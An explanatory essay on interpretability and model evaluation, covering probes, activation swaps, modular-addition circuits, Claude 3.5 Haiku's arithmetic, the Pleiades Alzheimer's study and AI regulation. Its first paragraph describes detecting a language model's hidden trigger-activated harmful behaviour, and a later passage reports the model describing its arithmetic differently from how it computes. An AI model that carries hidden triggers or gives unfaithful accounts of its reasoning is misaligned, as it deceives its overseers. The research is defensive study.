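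Probes are still useful to someone who only wants a detector. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a language model with a hidden harmful behaviour, which appeared when the prompt contained a trigger such as the year 2024. The researchers built a simple probe from prompts unrelated to the trigger, and it detected the triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99. They suggested that the model's internal activity differed so much between triggered and untriggered cases that many probes would have separated them. The probe could therefore warn of the behaviour without revealing which computation caused it.

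### Changing the activations

To learn whether a network uses some information, researchers can remove it and see whether the output suffers. A method called amnesic probing subtracts the part of the activations that a probe reads. If h is the list of activations and w the list of the probe's weights, the new activations are

h − (h·w / |w|²) × w.

In the adding network, if a = 1 and b = 2, then h is (1, 2) and the probe outputs 3. The subtraction leaves (−0.5, 0.5), for which the probe outputs 0. But a = 4 and b = 5 also leave (−0.5, 0.5), so the method has removed much of the information about a and b separately, along with their sum. A drop in accuracy would therefore not show that the network had been using the sum. If accuracy did not drop, the reason might be that the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere.

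Swapping is more informative because a hypothesis about the network then predicts a particular new output. Suppose researchers think the network first calculates a + b, stores the result in a certain place, and then adds c. They run the network on 4, 5 and 8 and record the activity in that place. Then they run it on 1, 2 and 3, replacing the activity there with the recorded activity. If they are right, the output will be 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct sum for either input.

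| What the place holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| a only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| b + c | 1 + 13 = 14 |
| The finished sum | 17 |
| Nothing the network uses later | 6 |

An output of 12 rules out the other four rows. It doesn't prove that the network has already added a and b, because a place in the network that held them separately would also give 12.

A causal abstraction test extends the swap to every intermediate step of a proposed algorithm and to many pairs of inputs. It needs a mapping between the values in the algorithm and activity in the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual score, which measures how closely the network's outputs match the algorithm's after the same swaps. A score of 1 on every step means the network responded to all the swaps as the algorithm would.

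Even a perfect score means little if the mapping is complicated enough. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a flexible enough mapping can match any network to a chosen algorithm, even if the network's weights are random. Powerful probes have the same problem, and the remedy is similar. Researchers can keep the mapping simple and test it on a random network first.

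### Modular addition

The best-known case in which researchers recovered a whole algorithm is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The standard experiment uses 113 positions instead of 12, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Small transformers trained on some of these questions first memorise the answers and fail on the rest. Much later in training, they abruptly improve on the held-out questions, which is called grokking.

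Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that these networks had learned to add by rotation. The method has three steps:

1. Turn each number into an angle. On the 12-hour clock, 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150.
2. Combine the two rotations using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Here the total is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.
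3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total. The right answer scores 1 and all others less.

The network never has to subtract 12, because a full turn leads back to the start. But with 113 positions, neighbouring answers are only about 3.2 degrees apart, so with only one rotation the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The networks avoid near-ties by using several rotations at different speeds and adding up the scores. For example, with a second rotation that turns 40 times as far per step, the right answer scores 2 and its closest rival 1.91. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight speeds.

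Nanda and colleagues traced these rotations in the weights and activations, then confirmed their account by removing particular rotation speeds from the network's calculation. This is much better evidence than a probe could give, and the account also explains the timing of grokking. The rotation method developed gradually while held-out performance was still poor. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), leftovers of the memorised answers interfered with it, and performance jumped only as training removed them. So for a time, held-out accuracy understated what the network had learned.

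Later work showed that models can learn the same task by different methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* describes experiments in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition, although it proposes a more abstract algorithm that would cover them all. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the rotations arise from random starting weights in simple two-layer networks.

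Researchers have had more trouble explaining how networks perform a wider family of tasks that includes combining permutations. Barez and colleagues recount that one group proposed an explanation in 2023, a second replaced it with a different one in 2024, and a third found both incomplete in 2025. All three groups studied small networks on tasks with exact mathematical rules, and such networks should be among the easiest to explain.

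### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

Language models also do sums, though they aren't trained only for that. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. A single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable network to imitate part of the model. This network has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once, and the researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. They then traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt. Because the imitation is imperfect, they treated the result as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

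Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" leading to "the sum is near 92". The other finds only the last digit, but exactly, with "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" leading to "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

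The model's method is less elegant than the rotations, and its errors should follow a pattern. If the estimate is off by more than five, the answer will tend to be wrong by exactly ten. Someone who saw only an accuracy score would have no reason to look for such errors.

The model also uses this method in other contexts. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict that an observation starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, which would not be expected if the model had memorised the reference.

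Lindsey and colleagues also used swaps on factual questions. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. It could have memorised this association or first worked out that the state is Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the answer became Sacramento. The model therefore uses the intermediate step, though a direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside it. *ADAG* (2026) notes that another team has since found very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model, so the finding is not limited to one company's system.

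In one medical example, the researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but features for the condition were active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. In another case, the model sensibly suggested asking a man with swollen ankles about chest pain, but the researchers could not tell whether it had considered the possible diagnoses. They warn that their tools don't justify trusting the model's medical answers without an expert.

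### Many explanations of one network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether tests like these single out one explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to do this. One is to check that at least one input is true, but not both. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either.

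The network was small enough for the researchers to test every circuit, or part of the network, that might do the job alone. With the rest of the network removed, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's activity could be interpreted as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways. The researchers then took two proposed algorithms and looked for where in the network each algorithm's steps might happen. They found 159 mappings that scored perfectly on swaps, including some for each algorithm. Many explanations can therefore fit the same network equally well, which is a counterpart to model multiplicity within a single model.

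When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network in the experiment had exactly one.

The task is probably part of the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, so few cases can expose a wrong explanation. Consistent with this, the number of explanations fell when the researchers trained a network to compute up to four logical rules at once. Modular addition has 12,769 inputs, which should rule out many more wrong explanations. But a harder task may not be enough. When the researchers trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

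A circuit that produces a behaviour on its own may be one of several routes through the network, and the whole network may hardly depend on it. Barez and colleagues recommend also removing the circuit to see whether the behaviour breaks down, and checking that other behaviours still work.

Méloux and colleagues mention a more relaxed reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to correct an error, but it doesn't support the claim that a network computes its answers the way the world produces the outcome, because another explanation of the same network might not match the world at all.

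### What remains unexplained in large models

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that they chose their published examples from the successes. Some of their interventions worked only at feature strengths far above normal, which suggests the features they found were only part of the mechanism.

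Inspecting a model's internals is better at confirming a suspected shortcut than at ruling shortcuts out. Researchers who swap one feature and see the predicted change have learned something about the model, even if they haven't examined much of the rest. But if they search a pneumonia network for features that identify the hospital and find none, such features may still exist in a part of the network they couldn't interpret.

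Automation may extend the coverage. *ADAG* labels and groups features without human help, and other researchers train language models to describe a network's activations in words. Barez and colleagues report a serious flaw in the second approach. The describing model often reconstructs the original input from the activations and guesses an explanation from that, so it can produce a convincing description without having identified the computation. They also report no clear benefit so far from giving such tools to AI agents that investigate other models.

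### From the model to the disease

Researchers can judge whether the network's method for arithmetic is sound because they know the right answer. In medicine they usually don't know it, and they could not learn it even from a complete account of the model. Even if someone had found a feature for asthma inside the Pittsburgh neural network and shown that suppressing it raised the predicted risk of death, the experiment would not have shown how asthma affects a patient's risk, because it changed only the network.

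An account of a model can still suggest what to investigate. In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published a study of Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that its partner Prima Mente had built to analyse DNA. The training data included fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood, along with chemical tags on the DNA called methylation. Prima Mente used the model to detect Alzheimer's disease from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had the diagnosis. The developers' preprint, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, describes the accuracy as high.

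Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that the model appeared to rely mostly on the length of DNA fragments. Probes could recover both a fragment's methylation and its length from the activations. To find out which mattered, the researchers broke the activations down into features, much as Lindsey and colleagues did, and estimated each feature's influence on the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

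The researchers then tested the idea without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate predictors, and kept the 11 that most consistently separated patients from healthy people in the original group. They applied a logistic regression using those 11 to a separate group of 25 people. For comparison, they built models the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

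| Predictors | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The result for fragment length is probably better than chance, since its whole interval is above 0.5. It is less certain that length generalises better than methylation, because with so few people the intervals overlap widely. The classifier scored 0.51 on Parkinson's data, no better than guessing, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general. But a classifier that had learned a quirk of how laboratories handled the Alzheimer's samples would probably fail on the Parkinson's data too.

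The study supports three claims to different degrees. The first is that Pleiades relies on fragment length. The evidence for this comes from estimates of influence, which are weaker evidence than changing the lengths and seeing how the diagnosis responds. The second is that fragment length helps to predict Alzheimer's in new patients. The evidence for this comes from 25 people, and Goodfire says that validation in larger groups is under way. The third claim, that the disease itself alters the fragments, is so far only a hypothesis. Many of the selected predictors measured unusually short fragments, which might come from cells in which the disease has disturbed the packaging of DNA. Goodfire acknowledges that length could instead be correlated with a confounder or reflect how the samples were collected, and that only laboratory experiments can establish a biological mechanism.

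## How evaluators can decide what accuracy shows

If fragment length predicts Alzheimer's disease in larger groups of people, a clinic could use it as a test without anyone knowing why the fragments differ, but a researcher looking for a treatment would need to know why. The same accuracy can be enough for one purpose and almost irrelevant to another, so evaluators should decide what a model is for before choosing how to test it.

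| Use | Example | Evidence needed | What evaluators can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting under unchanged conditions | An insurer estimates next year's pneumonia deaths | Accuracy and calibration on recent held-out cases, a check for data leakage, and monitoring for change | Knowledge of causes or of the model's workings |
| Forecasting under distribution shift | A hospital adopts a model built elsewhere | External validation at sites that differ in the relevant ways, and stress tests for suspected shortcuts | A full causal model, if the tests cover the changes they expect |
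| Choosing whom to treat | A hospital decides which pneumonia patients can go home | A randomised trial of decisions made with the model, or past data plus defensible causal assumptions | Knowledge of the model's workings, if there is a good trial |
| Explaining a phenomenon | A biologist asks why DNA fragments are shorter in Alzheimer's patients | A causal hypothesis, tested by intervening on the phenomenon itself | High accuracy, since a weak predictor can still point to a real cause |

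### Matching the evidence to the use

Evaluators can easily mistake a forecast under changed conditions for one under unchanged conditions. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, discuss a network that replaced a slow physical calculation inside a climate model. It was highly accurate on its test cases but failed when the sea surface was more than 4 degrees Celsius warmer than in training. People use climate models to study a warmer world, so the test cases came from the wrong conditions.

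AlphaFold 2 has mostly avoided this problem. Buijsman and Durán quote a biological explanation that the library of known structures for single protein domains is almost complete. A newly discovered protein is therefore rarely a new kind of case. They also quote a warning about haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. AlphaFold accurately predicts the fold of a single haemoglobin chain, although in nature the chain would never take that shape without haem, the iron-containing group it holds. The prediction is right for someone who wants the usual structure, but it would mislead someone asking about an intervention, such as what happens to the chain in a cell that cannot make haem.

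Machine learning can also help answer causal questions, but usually through methods designed for them. *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning* (Buijsman, 2023) describes one by Sen and colleagues that uses a classifier's accuracy as evidence. Buijsman's textbook example of a misleading correlation, between ice cream sales and drownings, shows how the method works. Researchers start with daily records of sales, drownings and temperature. They then create artificial days by replacing each day's drownings with the number from another day that was about equally warm. In this artificial set, sales and drownings can be related only through temperature. The researchers train a network to tell real days from artificial ones. If it does no better than guessing, there is no sign of any link beyond temperature. If it does much better, some other link probably exists, though the result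 doesn't show its direction or rule out a second confounder.

Buijsman also discusses methods that extract a causal diagram from an ordinary predictive network. He regards these diagrams as starting points for research and expects many of them to be wrong, because such networks often fail to account for confounders.

### The severity principle

High accuracy is informative in the ice cream example because the researchers designed the comparison so that weather alone could not produce high accuracy. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has developed this idea into a general account of evidence. Under her severity principle, passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. The held-out test of the pneumonia models was not a severe test of whether they had captured the effect of asthma, because a model with the asthma rule was bound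 to do well on it.

A numerical example shows how much the severity of a test matters. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 0.30 probability of tracking the mechanism, and assumes for simplicity that it otherwise relies on a shortcut. This is like drawing the model at random from 1,000 models, of which 300 track the mechanism and 700 use shortcuts. The table shows how many of each kind pass a series of tests.

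| Test passed | Chance of passing if the model tracks the mechanism | Chance of passing if it uses a shortcut | Mechanism models left | Shortcut models left | Probability that it tracks the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 300 | 700 | 0.30 |
| Held-out accuracy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 285 | 630 | 0.31 |
| First stress test | 0.8 | 0.2 | 228 | 126 | 0.64 |
| Second, independent stress test | 0.8 | 0.2 | 182 | 25 | 0.88 |

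Good held-out accuracy hardly changes the evaluator's opinion, because nearly all the shortcut models have it too. Each stress test removes four fifths of the remaining shortcut models but only a fifth of the others.

The last step depends on the tests being independent. Suppose the first test swaps the left-right markers on X-rays and the second crops off the edges of the image, where the markers usually are. Most shortcut models that pass the first test rely on something other than markers, so cropping will not affect them much. If 60% of them pass the second test, 76 remain instead of 25, and the probability is 0.71. If the second test only repeats the first, every model that passed once passes again, and the probability stays at 0.64. An evaluator who wrongly treated the repeat as independent would report 0.88.

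If the model fails the first stress test, the probability drops to 0.10, because 504 shortcut models fail it and only 57 of the others do. Passing an independent second test would bring the probability back up to 0.31, where it was before either test, so evaluators need to know about failed tests as well as passed ones. If a developer ran four such independent tests, passed two and reported only those two, readers would calculate a probability of 0.88 instead of the 0.31 that all four results give.

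The 0.2 pass rate for shortcut models is the hardest figure to justify. Evaluators can estimate it for one shortcut by training models to use that shortcut and counting how many pass, much as Drenkow and colleagues added artificial marks to skin images. But the estimate does not apply to shortcuts nobody has thought of. Suppose half of the shortcut models rely on features the marker test does not cover and pass it 80% of the time, as the mechanism models do. The average pass rate for shortcut models is then 0.5, and a pass raises the probability only from 0.31 to 0.42. Passing the marker test is therefore strong evidence that a model does not rely on markers, but much weaker evidence that it tracks the disease.

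Mayo would object to the starting figure of 0.30, since she does not think scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses in this way. Her approach needs only the chance that a shortcut model would have failed: 10% for the held-out test, 80% for one stress test, and 96% for at least one of two independent stress tests. This avoids an arbitrary starting figure, which can greatly affect the result. An evaluator who began at 0.05 would reach only 0.47 after the same three passes. But someone deciding whether to use the model usually wants to know how likely it is to be sound, and they can't work that out from the chance that a bad model would have failed without some idea of how common bad models are.

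### Does anyone need to understand the model?

So far, understanding a model has mattered only as a way to predict its behaviour. Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, argued in 2019 that doctors have long used treatments without understanding how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that patients benefited justified using both drugs.

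London adds that plausible explanations have often led doctors astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed that this was wrong. Researchers also expected large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial early because people taking the supplements developed cancer and died at higher rates than those who weren't. London also notes that an experienced doctor's judgement is itself hard to inspect.

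London asks for more than accuracy. He wants regulators to restrict each system to the specific tasks for which it has been shown to work, and developers to test systems on data from varied settings and compare them with ordinary care in trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients. Like Lasko and colleagues, he blames the asthma problem on how people used the data. He thinks a readable model might even have made the mistake more tempting, because people tend to take a plausible association for a cause.

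Buijsman and Durán describe a related position in philosophy, "computational reliabilism", which Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018. On this view, a person is justified in believing a model's output if the model is reliable, and the signs of reliability include validation, robustness checks, a record of successful use and expert knowledge. Buijsman and Durán acknowledge that the account does not explain how to combine these signs or how to tell which cases a model is reliable for. The severity calculation is one way to combine them, if the evaluator can estimate how often an unreliable model would show each sign.

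Critics of London's position point to distribution shift. A lithium tablet made today is the same as one made for a trial 30 years ago, and the human body has hardly changed since, but a medical model's inputs depend on scanners, billing codes and doctors' habits, any of which can change within months. London recommends auditing models after deployment, but an audit usually finds a fault only after it has affected some patients. Knowing what a model relies on can help a hospital act earlier. For example, a hospital that knew its sepsis model used antibiotic orders could retest the model before changing its rules for prescribing antibiotics. This seems to be the best practical argument for understanding, although it is a stronger argument for knowing which inputs the model relies on than for knowing every step of its computation.

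Some philosophers also reply that patients' outcomes depend on more than accuracy. In an invented example, an opaque model detects 90% of patients with a dangerous infection, but doctors act on only 60% of its correct alerts, so they treat 54% of those patients because of the model. If a readable model detects 80% and doctors act on 75% of its correct alerts, they treat 60%. The less accurate model would be better for patients, as long as it did not cause many more false alarms. London could accept this, because the readable model would do better in a trial that measured patients' outcomes. The experiments on heatmaps and written explanations suggest that nobody should assume this advantage without such a trial.

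Another objection is that accountability is hard when nobody can tell what the model responded to. When a model contributes to a patient's death, the hospital has to find out whether the error was rare bad luck or a fault that will harm other patients. It can rerun the case with altered inputs, but only if it kept the exact model and data.

Patients may also have a claim to reasons, which evidence of benefit cannot satisfy. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* examines the issue under four principles of medical ethics, of which respect for patients' autonomy is the most relevant here. A doctor who prescribes lithium cannot fully explain how it works, but can explain why it suits this patient, for instance because another drug failed and she prefers lithium's side effects to a third drug's. A doctor who passes on an opaque model's recommendation may not know whether the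 model considered the earlier failure, and the model may have no information about her preferences. A post-hoc explanation could make the recommendation sound reasoned without giving her the true reasons for it. Her claim therefore supports using a readable model, or having a doctor who can defend the decision on other grounds, more than it supports attaching explanations to an opaque model.

London and his critics agree that held-out accuracy is insufficient, and both can accept a trial as the best evidence that using a model helps patients. London's case is strongest for tools like the AI-supported mammography in the MASAI trial, when a screening programme uses the software much as the trial did. It is weaker for a model that a hospital buys without a trial, or whose inputs will soon change. Even after a perfect trial, the two sides would still disagree about whether a patient is owed reasons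 for a decision that is likely to benefit her.

### What official bodies ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed an approach close to London's. It published FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) as non-binding draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover AI used to discover drugs. FDA defines a model's credibility as trust in its performance for a particular "context of use", and recommends seven steps:

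1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's role and what other evidence the company will use.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of FDA's invented examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The risk is high because there is no other evidence to reveal an error, which could kill someone. In another example, a model checks from images whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. Errors would also be serious, but staff measure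 a sample from every batch as well, so FDA rates the risk as medium. The higher the risk, the more evidence FDA expects.

The example of the life-threatening reaction has the same weakness as the pneumonia models, because everyone in the earlier trials of the drug stayed in hospital. If staff stopped some reactions early, the model could underestimate the danger at home. The FDA asks companies to explain how well their test data match the intended use, and a careful company would raise the issue in that explanation.

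FDA also asks for test data that are independent of the training data, for example from a different trial or health system, and for confidence intervals on every performance estimate. If a person will work with the model, FDA asks the company to test the two together. It also asks companies to describe the model's inputs, design and training, and to explain why they chose that approach. Companies could do all this without showing that the model tracks the biology. The draft does not require evidence that it does, though such evidence would be welcome because FDA counts anything that supports a model's credibility.

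The guidance has remained a draft for longer than many companies probably expected. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft in June 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer have made the pace of its AI plans uncertain, although the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority.

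In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten principles for using AI in drug development. *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes parts of them as mandatory, but FDA says developers "can consider" them. The alert also says that companies should disclose the limits of a model's explainability under ICH M15, an international guideline on using models in drug development. Disclosing those limits is different from having to show that the model is right about causes.

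The FDA (2026) has so far issued only a discussion paper, in August, on generative AI in medical devices. It suggests testing these systems somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first with benchmarks and then in clinical conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the clinical confirmation could range from a study of past patient data to a prospective study, depending on the device. The benchmarks would need careful checking, because language models can answer many medical image questions without the image.

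TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a checklist of 27 items for researchers who report models that predict a diagnosis or a patient's future health. Researchers who follow it describe their patients, data, predictors and missing values, report performance measures such as calibration, and give enough detail about the model for others to test it. Their model could still rely on a shortcut, but readers would have a better chance of noticing, for example by seeing that the sick and healthy patients came from different hospitals.

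The European Union's AI Act is binding law and requires developers of AI for uses it classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, state the accuracy in the instructions, and make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

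The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses one of the listed high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right does not cover a medical device that is high-risk only because of product safety law, so a patient could have a right to an explanation of a triage decision but not of a scan result. The right will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the rules that define the listed uses as high-risk begin to apply. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which began in August 2026, does not include explaining how the system works.

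European liability law may put more pressure on companies to explain their models. Member states must adopt a revised Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a claimant who wants a court to presume a defect because of technical complexity must show that the complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and that a defect is likely, unless the manufacturer withholds evidence. Crowell & Moring describe the rule somewhat more broadly, warning that courts will presume a product defective if its manufacturer cannot explain how the AI reached an output.

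FDA does ask about mechanisms in one neighbouring area, the replacement of animal tests with methods such as cell cultures, miniature organs on chips and computer models. It published draft guidance on these methods in March 2026. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) reports that FDA wants to know whether a method's physiology and mechanisms correspond to the human biology relevant to the decision.

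| Document | Status | Performance | Description or explanation | Evidence about mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI in drug decisions | Non-binding draft, 2025 | Tests on independent data, matched to the risk | Inputs, design and training | Not required |
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting checklist, 2024 | Full report of results | Enough detail for others to test the model | Not required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Law, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Appropriate accuracy and robustness | Information for users, and explanations of some decisions | Not required |
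| FDA draft on replacements for animal tests, as described by National Law Review | Draft, 2026 | Reliable, reproducible and adequate for the use | Technical description of the method | Asks whether the mechanisms match human biology |

Evidence about mechanism is most valuable when people must act before they can observe the outcome, or when conditions will differ from any in which someone has tested the model. A company that wants to replace an animal test with another method often has to judge whether a drug is safe before any person has taken it. It can't compare the method's prediction for that drug with what happens to patients, so the method's similarity to human biology is one of the few reasons to believe the prediction. A hospital with a sepsis model, by contrast, can check it against its own patients every week.
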